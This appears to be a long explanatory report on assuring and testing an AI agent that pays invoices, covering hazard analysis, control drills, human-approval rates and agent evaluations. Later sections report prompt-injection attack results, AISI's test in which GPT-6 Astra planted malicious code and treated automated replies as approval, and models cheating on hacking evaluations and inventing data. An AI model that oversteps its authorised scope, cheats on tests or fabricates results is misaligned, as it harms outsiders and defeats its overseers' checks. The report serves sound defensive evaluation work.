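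The second method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), checks whether a written plan assigns every responsibility and provides the information needed to carry it out. Carlucci and colleagues applied it to the safety frameworks that AI developers publish, together with related reports and laws. They found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. Four responsibilities had no named owner, including the authority to pause or restrict a model and the duty to report incidents. The documents named someone who could expand a deployment but nobody who could scale it back. The companies may well have assigned these roles internally, but outsiders can't verify that.

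The third, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), looks for harm that builds up from ordinary variation in people's work. The researchers used it to describe a gradual drift in which staff grant exceptions to permissions and remove alerts that have never caught anything. Meanwhile, the review rules stay the same even though the volume of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken the safeguards. STPA is less suited to finding this drift because no single command is clearly unsafe.

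Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm any of these hazards at a real company, and they did not rank them because they had no data on how often such events occur. Their FRAM analysis assumes that nobody is deliberately trying to evade the safeguards, so it can't cover an agent that does. The study gives developers specific questions to investigate, but it isn't evidence that any of them has lost control of an agent or is about to.

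### Comparison with failure mode and effects analysis

Many engineers would start with an older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They list the components, ask how each one can fail, and trace the effects. In many versions, they also score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first.

In an FMEA of the invoice agent, reviewers would ask what happens if the approval queue goes down. If large payments would go through without review, the engineers can make the software refuse them during an outage. But the FMEA would probably miss the double payment caused by the overnight update, since no component fails. STPA can find both problems, because an outage is one way for a payment to go out before the clerk has decided on it.

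| | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | A list of components | A list of losses |
| Finds best | Broken or unavailable parts | Unsafe commands, missing information and bad timing |
| Tends to miss | Harm in which nothing fails | Contexts that the analysts don't think of |
| Main cost | Grows with the number of parts | Trained analysts and many scenarios |

STPA quickly creates a lot of work. The control structure above has six commands, and checking each against four types of unsafe action gives 24 questions. If each question produced two unsafe actions with four possible causes each, the analysts would have 192 scenarios to work through.

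Leveson and Thomas nevertheless report that STPA costs much less than the traditional methods and that in every comparison it found all the scenarios the other methods found, and many more. However, Leveson created STPA, and she and Thomas refer readers to STPA workshop presentations for details of the comparisons. Carlucci and colleagues set FMEA aside because it is less suited to hazards that emerge from interactions. They didn't run FMEA on their coding agent, so their study can't show what it would have missed.

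The argument that STPA covers more hazards is convincing even without those comparisons, because a method that looks for failed parts has no obvious way to find harm that occurs when no part has failed. The claim about cost is much less certain. A company with limited time could apply STPA only to "release payment" and use FMEA for the payment software and the approval queue, where it is clear what counts as a failure.

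### Would another analyst find the same hazards?

Carlucci and colleagues accept the common objection that STPA's results depend on who does the analysis. Analysts have to decide which losses count, where the system ends and who is a controller, and other people working from the same documents would plausibly have found different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues respond that STPA records these judgements so that others can examine them.

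Leveson and Thomas say the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete, but analysts still have to think of the contexts in which an action would be unsafe. An analyst who doesn't know that the company accepts partial deliveries could write a requirement that blocks valid invoices and not notice the mistake.

Training and structure may reduce the variation. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a formal way to write scenarios that should help beginners who get stuck and let reviewers look for gaps. In *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, Thomas (2024) reports that the approach had been tested for eight years, but that people still need practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to suggest loss scenarios and warn that this can skew which ones analysts consider.

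Most of the available comparisons are between methods. Leveson and Thomas mention cases in which analysts examined a system without being told that it had already had an accident, and only STPA found the cause. This is a better test than counting hazards, because there is a real accident to find. But they give no figures, and the cases don't show a buyer how closely two STPA teams would agree. FMEA results could also vary between teams, because somebody has to think of the ways each part can fail.

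A company can measure how much analysts disagree about its own system by having two of them review it separately. Suppose one finds 20 unsafe control actions and the other finds 15, with 12 on both lists, for a total of 23 different actions. A formula that biologists use to estimate animal populations gives an estimated total of 20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25, which suggests that both analysts missed about two. The true total is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

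### When agents pass errors to each other

Some secure designs require splitting the invoice agent into a reader and a payer, which limits prompt injection but creates a new connection for reviewers to analyse. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, warns that agents which are safe individually don't necessarily form a safe system. It groups deployments by who governs the agents: one organisation, several organisations under shared rules, or no common authority.

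Even within one organisation, an agent may accept another's mistake as valid input. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When another agent was asked to look up the list, it created an empty file with a suitable name, which the others took as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

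The invoice system could end up treating a guess as a fact more quickly. Suppose a supplier emails "your goods should be with you by now", and the reader enters "goods received: yes" on its form. The payer never sees the email, so it can't tell that this is only the supplier's guess. Reid and colleagues recommend structured forms for passing work between agents, but a false answer can still be properly formatted. They also recommend recording where shared information came from. If the form had to cite a warehouse record, the payer's software could reject an answer that came from an email.

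Adding another agent to check the first one's work helps less than it might seem. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. This is an example of common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail for the same reason. Using models from different companies may reduce the problem, but AI Village already had a mix of models from different companies.

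### When agents delegate work

An agent that gives work to another agent becomes its controller, so analysts can apply the four types of unsafe control action to "delegate" and "stop" as well. Suppose the invoice agent starts several helper agents to chase missing paperwork. The finance manager halts the invoice agent, but nothing passes the command on, so the helpers keep emailing suppliers. In STPA, the missing "stop" command to the helpers is an unsafe control action.

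Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down an agent should also shut down every agent it started, and that helpers should have a time limit in case this fails. Authority should narrow at each step. A helper that looks for a delivery note needs to read one supplier's correspondence but shouldn't inherit the power to pay.

Delegation can also bring back the confused deputy problem between the company's own agents. If the reader could ask the payer to "settle this urgently", the payer might treat the request as authorised because it came from inside the company. The accounting software should therefore check the company's records before each payment, whichever agent asked for it.

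### When agents belong to different organisations

The invoice company may end up in a system with several owners without deciding to, because its agent emails queries to suppliers and a supplier may start using an agent to answer them. Reid and colleagues warn that an organisation can easily overlook this change. The company's analysts now have a controller in their diagram whose instructions, permissions and model they can't inspect.

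Hazards can arise when two companies' agents use the same term with different meanings. For example, a supplier's agent reports "delivery confirmed" when it has booked a date, and another company's invoice agent records that the goods have arrived. Both agents filled in the field correctly by their own company's definition. A shared form only ensures that the companies use the same field, so they also need to agree on what the terms in it mean.

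Mistakes are also harder to undo once another company has acted on them. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer who authorises an agent to spend $20,000, realises during the negotiation that the figure should have been $10,000, and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Within one company, a manager could cancel the order, but here the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period would have given them time to withdraw.

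Such cases are mostly simulations or hypothetical examples so far. Few of the companies Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 were deliberately connecting agents to one another, so nobody yet knows how often these failures will occur in practice.

If something goes wrong, each company's logs stop at its own boundary, and investigators may be unable to join the two records. Each company's tests stop at that boundary too. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations test their agents together in a shared environment. If a supplier refuses, the invoice company can build a substitute for the supplier's agent, but the results will depend on how well the company has guessed the real agent's behaviour.

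## How do reviewers check that operational controls work?

Suppose the invoice company has made the changes its reviewers asked for. The payment tool takes account numbers from the supplier register, and each approval covers one exact payment. The accounting software limits the agent to £750,000 a day and five payments a minute. The company has written these controls into a policy, and assessors must now check whether the running system matches it.

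NIST's guide to assessing controls, SP 800-53A (NIST, 2022), has three methods: examine, interview and test. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), a companion guide, defines them. Assessors examine something by reviewing, inspecting or analysing it, and interview by discussing it with the people involved. They test a mechanism or activity by exercising it under specified conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do.

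A reviewer could apply all three to the £5,000 approval rule:

- She reads the policy, opens the live settings, and finds the same threshold in both.
- She asks the clerk what happens when the approval queue is down, and learns that someone in IT "lets the urgent ones through".
- She takes the queue offline in a copy of the system and submits an invoice for £5,001.

A written policy is weak evidence that a control works because it records what somebody intended when they wrote it. The wording would be the same whether or not payments went through unreviewed during an outage. Examining the mechanism itself gives better evidence, and NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview* distinguishes this from reading a document that someone else wrote about it. For least privilege, Ross and Pillitteri include the system's own list of privileged accounts among the things to examine, and that list may contain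 accounts the policy's author forgot.

The £5,001 invoice test shows only that the rule held once, in a copy. To show that it held all quarter, the reviewer also needs the quarter's records and has to decide how many payments to sample.

Sometimes an assessor can't get the evidence, for instance because an accounting supplier won't release its logs. Ross and Pillitteri allow only two findings, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied". The second also covers cases where the assessor had too little information to decide, so a control isn't recorded as working when the evidence for it is missing.

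### Prevent, detect, correct

A preventive control, such as the payment limit, stops an unwanted action before it happens. A detective control, such as an alert, reveals the action during or after it. A corrective control limits or repairs the damage, for example by halting the agent or restoring its records.

Each type of control needs a different test. For a preventive control, the tester attempts the forbidden action and checks that it is blocked. For a detective control, she triggers the event it should detect and checks that the right person notices in time. For a corrective control, she starts with a system that has gone wrong, measures how long the repair takes, and checks what remains unfixed.

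The company needs controls for prevention, detection and correction, but it can't always substitute one for another. An alert is useless if nobody can act on it, and correction works poorly for payments because the recipient may already have withdrawn the money. Prevention therefore matters more for the payment tool than for the agent's notes, which the company can delete.

### Tests for the invoice agent

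The table lists a claim, a test, the evidence and a typical failure for each main control. The claims contain numbers and conditions wherever possible, because no test could disprove a vague claim such as "the company monitors payments appropriately".

| Control | Claim | Test | Evidence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limits (preventive) | The agent can pay only active suppliers in the register | Use the agent's credential to pay an unregistered account, then a supplier suspended an hour ago | Refusals in the accounting software's log | The software checks permissions only at start-up |
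| Human approval (preventive) | A clerk checks every payment above £5,000 | Put invoices with known errors in the queue without telling the clerk | Share of the errors that the clerk refuses, and time per decision | The clerk approves everything |
| Spending and rate limits (preventive) | Payments stop at £750,000 a day and five a minute | Submit payments just below and just above each limit, then several at once | Refusals and running totals | The count returns to zero when the software restarts |
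| Logging (detective) | Every payment appears in the log with its invoice and result | Compare the log with the bank's record | A list of entries that don't match | The log contains requests but not results |
| Monitoring alerts (detective) | The finance manager sees an alert within five minutes of a burst of payments | Cause a burst at a quiet hour | Times of the burst, the alert and the manager's reply | Alerts go to someone who has left |
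| Emergency stop (corrective) | All agent payments end within ten minutes of an alert | Run an unannounced drill | A timed record, ending with a refused payment | The model stops but queued payments still go out |
| Rollback (corrective) | The company can restore the last approved version within an hour | Install a faulty version in a copy, let it work, then restore | Versions, notes and balances before and after | False notes in memory survive |
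| Change approval (preventive) | No new model, instruction, tool or permission goes live without a recorded decision | Compare the live configuration with the approvals, and try to install an unapproved instruction | Unapproved differences, and a refused installation | An urgent fix goes live and nobody reviews it later |

Testers can safely run some of these tests on the live system by paying £1 to an account the company owns. Tests of the daily limit should run on a copy of the system, because reaching the limit on the live one would block payments to genuine suppliers. The tester then has to confirm that the copy has the same settings as the live system.

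### Reconciling the log with the bank

A reviewer can't tell from a log alone whether entries are missing, so she needs a second record that the agent doesn't produce. For payments, the bank has one. The reviewer should download it herself or get it directly from the bank, because an export that passes through the agent's software could lack the same entries as the log.

The accounting software sends most payments to the bank in an overnight batch, and urgent ones at once. The reviewer picks a Tuesday and takes every payment in the agent's log for that day and every payment the bank made from the account in Tuesday's batch or as an urgent payment. She first matches the two lists by each payment's unique reference, then compares the amount and the account.

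The log has 940 payments and the bank has 941. If she compared only the totals, she would find a difference of one and might put it down to timing. Matching the entries gives a different result:

| Result | Payments | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, amount and account agree | 932 | Nothing to explain |
| Same reference, different amount | 2 | The bank added a fee to two overseas payments |
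| In the log only | 6 | Four missed the batch and went out on Wednesday. The bank rejected two, but the log lists them as paid |
| In the bank's record only | 7 | Three were left over from Monday. A clerk made one by hand. The payment tool sent two again after a timeout and logged only the first attempt. One, for £4,900, has no explanation |

The totals differ by one, but 15 payments need an explanation. Seven are timing differences and three are harmless. The two rejected payments mean suppliers are still waiting for money, and the two repeats mean the company may have paid twice. She asks the accounting supplier which credential and computer were used to submit the £4,900 payment. It came from an old payment script that still has a working key, which the architecture review should have found.

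She could also test the daily reconciliation that the company's staff perform. She would make a £1 payment with the agent's credential from outside the agent and see whether anyone reports it the next morning. The company can also automate the reconciliation, and NIST (2016) treats an automated comparison of the desired and actual state as a form of testing.

Reconciliation doesn't reveal a fraudulent payment that appears correctly in both records. In the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement scenario, for example, the attacker's payments would match. To find them, reviewers would need a third record, such as a log of deliveries to the warehouse.

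Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou (2026) make a similar distinction in *Auditable LLM Autonomy for Operational Decision-Making*. They call a record complete if it contains what a reviewer needs to reconstruct a decision, and sufficient if it shows that the evidence supported the decision at the time. A record might be complete, with the invoice, the order, the checks and the payment, but insufficient because it shows that the agent relied on a delivery record that was three days old. They also warn against accepting an agent's explanation in place of a record. If the agent writes "I confirmed the delivery", the reviewer should look for the database query.

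### An unannounced stop drill

The finance manager doesn't know about the drill in advance, because if she did, it would mostly measure how fast she acts when she is waiting for an alert. The finance director and one engineer know about it and can call it off.

The tester registers a test supplier with a bank account that the company owns. She places one £1 payment in the overnight batch and sends another as urgent. Then she imitates a thief who has stolen the agent's payment credential by running a script that uses it to submit £1 payments at five a minute, the most the rate limit allows. The script delays genuine invoices while it runs, which is one reason not to hold a drill every week.

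| Minutes after the alert | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The monitor sends an alert |
| 7 | The manager opens it |
| 11 | She presses stop, and the orchestration software stops calling the model |
| 18 | An engineer revokes the payment credential |
| 26 | The accounting software refuses a payment from the script for the first time |
| 41 | A clerk removes the last test payment from the overnight batch |

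The control fails because payments continued for longer than the ten minutes the company claimed. The least obvious part of the delay is the eight minutes after the engineer revoked the credential. The accounting software had checked the credential when the script's session opened and didn't check it again until the session expired. A tester who stopped the clock at revocation would have missed those eight minutes, so she has to keep submitting payments until the software refuses one.

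Five payments a minute of £5,000 each come to £650,000 over 26 minutes. A thief would still need an account in the register, but one dishonest supplier would be enough. If the attacker controlled the agent through an email instead, the stop button would end his payments after 11 minutes, with £275,000 lost. The £750,000 daily limit would prevent neither loss if the agent had paid little else that morning.

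Payments already in progress need separate treatment. The clerk could delete the ones in the batch because they hadn't left the company, but the urgent payment had, so the company could only ask the bank to try to recover it. The tester also restarts the agent and reconciles the records again, because if the purchase-order database still lists a deleted payment as pending, the agent may never pay that supplier.

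The drill suggests two repairs. The accounting software should check the credential for every payment. The monitor should also be able to suspend payments automatically when it detects a burst, which removes the 11-minute wait for a person. False alarms would then delay genuine payments, but a late payment is usually easier to fix than a stolen one.

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) proposes quarterly stop drills with timing records. It also proposes that companies deliberately terminate agents and feed them corrupted tool responses to confirm that the safeguards respond in practice. The company could also vary its own drills, for instance by holding one while the finance manager is on holiday.

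### A rollback drill

Rollback returns the agent to an earlier approved version. The tester installs a faulty instruction in a copy of the system, such as one to treat every invoice as already paid, and lets the agent process 50 invoices. She then asks the operations team to restore the previous version, without telling them what the fault was.

The team can easily restore the instruction, but the agent has also written 50 notes falsely marking invoices as paid. If these notes remain, the restored version will not pay those invoices. The team has to identify every affected invoice, delete the false notes and process the invoices again. In the live system, it would also have to deal with any emails the agent had sent, since it could not recall them.

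A rollback can bring back old problems. If the team restores a full backup from last week, it may reactivate a supplier that the fraud team suspended yesterday. To test for this, the tester should suspend a supplier and revoke a key after the backup is made, then roll back and check that both stay blocked. She should also confirm that the old model is still available, because its provider may have withdrawn it.

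### How much does human approval catch?

Companies often rely on human approval for an agent's riskiest actions. Some of the most direct evidence on how well this works comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents.

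The approval rates for commands and plans don't show how carefully people review them. If 97 out of 100 commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 of them. People may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. To find out whether people catch dangerous requests, someone has to plant one and see whether they approve it.

Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts in a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a model that decides whether to allow an action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

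The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a clerk responsible for real money. But they knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it was making the classifier the default in place of manual prompts. Even so, a rate of 13.6% for clearly dangerous commands is low enough to undermine any safety claim that rests on frequent, routine prompts.

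The classifier itself makes mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an earlier version, reports that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. It also missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few actions the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history.

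These errors partly result from a deliberate trade-off. A fast first filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the excessive actions. A slower second stage rechecks the flagged actions, which removes most of the false alarms but also lets some dangerous actions through. Anthropic says the classifier is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in a later announcement it still recommends that users review such changes themselves.

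The study gives the invoice company a reason to test its own clerk. Approving an £8,000 payment against an order is a different task from judging a computer command, and a clerk with 20 large invoices a day may do much better than a programmer with hundreds of prompts. The company can check by planting a few wrong invoices each month. Telukunta and colleagues would require approval only for high-consequence actions, which limits the number of decisions. The company can also make each decision easier by showing the invoice beside the order and highlighting any differences.

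### Review under a rising volume of work

An approval step that works at today's volume may become less effective as the agent does more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling each engineer's output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they go in.

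| | Change |
|---|---|
| Pull requests | 3.1 times the early-2025 level |
| Developers acting as reviewers | 1.5 times |
| Load per reviewer | 2.0 times |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% to 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | About 39% to 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% to 84% |

As review work increased, the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

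The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They caution that the reversal rate misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. A reviewer can also approve a good change without comment after reading it carefully. The study shows that human review became less common and produced fewer comments as volume grew, but not how many errors the missing reviews would have caught.

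When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, AI-written changes were about as likely as others to get a human review. They received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to completion. This fits with reviewers running short of time rather than trusting AI too much.

Other studies find similar pressure, though less consistently. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, found that 77.8% of respondents had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few very active contributors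 may account for much of it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that automated review solves the volume problem, but its data are correlational, and overloaded teams may be the ones that adopt it.

An invoice clerk's time is limited, just as a code reviewer's is. If she has 60 invoices to approve each day and each takes four minutes, she spends four hours on them. At 180 invoices, the work takes 12 hours, and one clerk can finish it only by checking each invoice less closely. The company should limit how many invoices each clerk approves per day and make the rest wait. Reviewers can check whether higher volume is making approvals less careful by plotting the time per decision and the share of planted errors caught against the daily volume.

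### When several controls amount to one

A company may argue that its controls are safe together even if each is imperfect. Suppose an account check, a clerk and a monitor each miss one wrong payment in ten. If their failures are independent, only one wrong payment in a thousand gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

But suppose all three controls compare the payment with the supplier register, and for one wrong payment in a hundred, the register itself contains the fraudster's account. All three then approve that payment. The combined miss rate is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%, which is 11 times the rate the company believed. Adding a fourth control that uses the same register would hardly help.

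In Anthropic's study, the classifier missed 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands. If the testers' successes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they should have refused about 16 of these (13.6%), but they refused only six. Some commands were apparently hard for both, so having a person approve every action would have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943.

Shared dependencies are often hard to see. A stop button may run on the orchestration software that has crashed, and an alert may go to a mailbox that the attacker controls. For critical paths, Telukunta and colleagues recommend using different underlying models for the controls, or providing evidence that the controls fail independently.

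The reviewer can look for these dependencies by listing what each control needs to work, including data, software, login service, network and staff. Any item that appears under several controls is worth testing. In a copy of the system, she puts a false account in the register, or turns off the login service, and records which controls still work. If the account check, the clerk and the monitor all accept the false account, the company should count them as one layer against that fraud. They may still be separate layers against duplicate payments, because the monitor can recognise a repeated reference without using the register.

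## How is an agent's behaviour tested, and can the results be trusted?

Operational controls limit what the invoice agent can do, but it still makes many decisions within those limits. Suppose the company ordered 40 boxes of paper at £46 each, for a total of £1,840, and the warehouse received every box. The supplier's invoice charges for 30 boxes plus a £460 "handling fee" that nobody agreed to. This also comes to £1,840, so accounting software that compares the invoice total with the value of the goods received would approve the payment. Only the agent reads the individual lines, so the company needs to know whether the agent will refer this invoice to a clerk.

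### How a test is built

To turn this case into a test, the tester has to settle six things:

- The scenario is the situation and the correct response. Here, the agent receives the invoice with the fee and should send it to a clerk without paying.
- The environment is a copy of the company's mailbox, databases and accounting software, with invented suppliers and no connection to the bank.
- The tools have the same names, permissions and error messages as the live ones.
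- The starting state is everything the agent can find when the run begins, including notes from earlier work. The tester restores it before each run, because a note left by the first run could give away the answer in the second.
- The scoring rule defines a pass. In this test, the payment list must contain nothing for the invoice, and the clerk's queue must contain it once.
- Repeated runs show how much the agent's behaviour varies. If it pays the fee in one run out of ten, a tester who runs the test once will probably see a pass.

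A rule that checks only the final state can miss harm the agent does before reaching it. The agent might email the supplier to dispute the fee and quote a competitor's prices, then refer the invoice correctly. The tester therefore has to score the agent's actions as well, without requiring one exact sequence. The invoice agent can look up the supplier first or the order first, but it must look up both before it pays.

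### Four kinds of test

| Kind | What the tester does | Example for the invoice agent | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task test | Gives the agent ordinary work | Process 500 past invoices with known outcomes | It handles an agreed share correctly |
| Boundary test | Gives it a case outside its authority or competence | Send an invoice in a currency that the policy doesn't cover | It hands the invoice to a clerk and stops |
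| Fault injection | Breaks something around the agent | Let the payment tool accept a payment but report a timeout | It checks whether the payment went through before trying again |
| Red teaming | Tries to make the agent fail, within agreed rules | Use emails to get another supplier's prices | It discloses none during the exercise |

*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a UK government framework for public services, recommends boundary tests that take a system outside its normal limits and check that it defers to people. It also advises teams to observe autonomous systems during long periods without supervision. For the invoice agent, this could mean simulating a month of work in which its notes accumulate. A false note from the third day might cause a wrong payment on the twentieth, and short tests that each start with no notes would not reveal this.

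The company can't rely on boundary tests alone, because an agent that refers every invoice to a clerk would pass most of them and save no work. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* explains that the AgentDojo benchmark measures an agent's usefulness as well as its resistance to attack, so it avoids this problem.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack uses the same text against every system. It is easy to repeat and useful for comparing versions, but developers can prepare for it, and a real fraudster can try something else. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies how the agent responds and changes the approach until something works.

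In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) on AgentDojo. Each scenario paired a legitimate task with a malicious one hidden in the data the agent had to read. An attack counted as successful if the agent completed the malicious task.

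The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then developed new attacks for this model using some of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplace. On other workplace tasks, which they had held back, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, so it did not depend on details of the tasks used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings.

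The model is now two years old, so neither percentage describes current agents, but the difference between them is still relevant. A company that ran only the existing attacks would have concluded that the agent resisted about nine in ten of them, even though a team that adapted its attacks could succeed four times in five.

CAISI also found that repeating attacks raised their average success rate across five malicious tasks from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attack had even an independent 10% chance of success on each attempt, 93% would succeed at least once in 25 attempts (1 − 0.9²⁵). The 80% result therefore suggests that some attacks had almost no chance however often CAISI repeated them, while others would eventually work.

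A fraudster can email the invoice agent every day at almost no cost, so the company should measure attack success over many attempts. It should also report each kind of harm separately. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, and an average across them doesn't show which attacks would do the most damage.

### Prompt injection results in 2026

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a much larger exercise hosted by Gray Swan, an AI security company. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. That finding alone is not very informative, because each model faced roughly 19,000 attempts on average. The models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and the more capable ones were not consistently safer.

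Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the reverse. The invoice company could therefore include attacks that have worked on a strong model when it builds its own test set. Resistance to attacks designed for a weak model would be poor evidence that its agent is secure.

The competition's settings limit how far its results apply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the paper on the competition, reports that the organisers turned off "thinking", the extra reasoning a model can do before it answers, for all but three models. They did this to be fair to models without the feature, but a company that uses thinking in its live agent would be running a different configuration from the one in which most models were tested.

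According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, Gray Swan held further rounds of the exercise up to August 2026, and several developers are now sponsoring a three-week contest to attack production agents. The contest should give buyers more relevant evidence, because attackers will also face the software around the model.

Developers' own claims are harder to use. In a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, OpenAI describes the model as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The invoice company can't tell from this comparison how often an attack would succeed against its own agent.

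Testing a complete product can also reveal attacks that no test of the model alone would find. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two conventional security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that could operate a computer for its user. At first, CAISI thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack and could take control of the agent's session about half the time. A software tester and a prompt injection specialist working separately might each have reported only a minor problem.

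### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

An agent can also exceed its limits without an attacker. In September 2026, AISI published a test of whether models given a difficult hacking exercise would attack people outside it. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, describe how it worked:

1. A language model wrote 100 scenarios. In each one, the agent had to break into a named target on a listed network, but earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident.
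2. Most runs began with a summary of the earlier work, like the one an agent writes when its record of a task grows too long. This placed the agent many hours into the exercise without the cost of running those hours.
3. A second model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, invented the result of every tool call. No action could reach a real system, an important precaution because AISI had found agents in an earlier cyber test acting against real people and organisations.
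4. The researchers ran each scenario five times, with up to 200 turns per run. Other language models scored the results, using instructions that the researchers had checked against human judgement.

The researchers looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that the target uses. Some agents created false identities, made harmless contributions to an open-source project to gain trust, and then tried to add malicious code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got as far as trying to add the code in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

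AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity, and Souly and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have stopped much of it. The researchers had also told the model that wrote the scenarios what kinds of situation were likely to provoke an attack. The 29.2% therefore does not estimate how often Astra attacks outsiders in ordinary use. The figure may be too low even for the test itself, because some runs reached their limit while the agent was still trying to create an account.

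Clearer instructions helped but did not solve the problem. In the ten scenarios that had most often triggered the problem in Astra, it reached the last stage in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", the number fell to 4 of 49. An owner should include such a line, but a failure rate of about 8% is too high to rely on it alone.

Part of the problem came from the software that ran the agent. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs, and the software always replied with an automatic message to continue and use its best judgement. Astra treated this message as approval in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that no person had written it. The invoice company should check what its orchestration software sends when the agent asks a question and no clerk is available.

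The two models ranked the other way round in OpenAI's own test. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both results could be accurate, because the scenarios differed. But a buyer who had seen only OpenAI's figure might have concluded that Astra reliably stays within its limits.

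Buyers should also ask whether the developer trained the model on scenarios similar to those in the tests, since good results on familiar scenarios might not carry over to new ones. OpenAI corrected its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the published account of its tests, on this point six days after release. It clarified which alignment tests it had built after training and added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

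### Faulty scoring

An incorrect scoring rule can make a safe agent look dangerous or a useless one look safe. CAISI had to fix bugs in AgentDojo's standard scenarios.

The tester can catch many scoring errors by putting simple scripts in the agent's place. For the handling-fee test, one script pays every invoice, another refers every invoice to a clerk, and a third does nothing. Only the second should pass. If the scoring rule checks only that no payment appears in the list, the script that does nothing will also pass, and so will an agent that crashes when it opens the email.

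Scripts are less useful when scoring requires judgement, such as deciding whether an email reveals confidential prices. Testers often have a language model do this scoring and have people check a sample of its decisions. But a model that scores one agent well may not work on the next. Souly and colleagues found that their tools sometimes missed Astra's remarks about being in a simulation because its written reasoning differed so much from that of earlier models. The company would need to repeat the human check whenever it changes the agent's model.

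### Scores that depend on cheating

An agent can also get the right result by a forbidden route. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. It found that every model examined in AISI's hacking tests tried to cheat. The agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, and probed the test software for the answer. The Decoder reports rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

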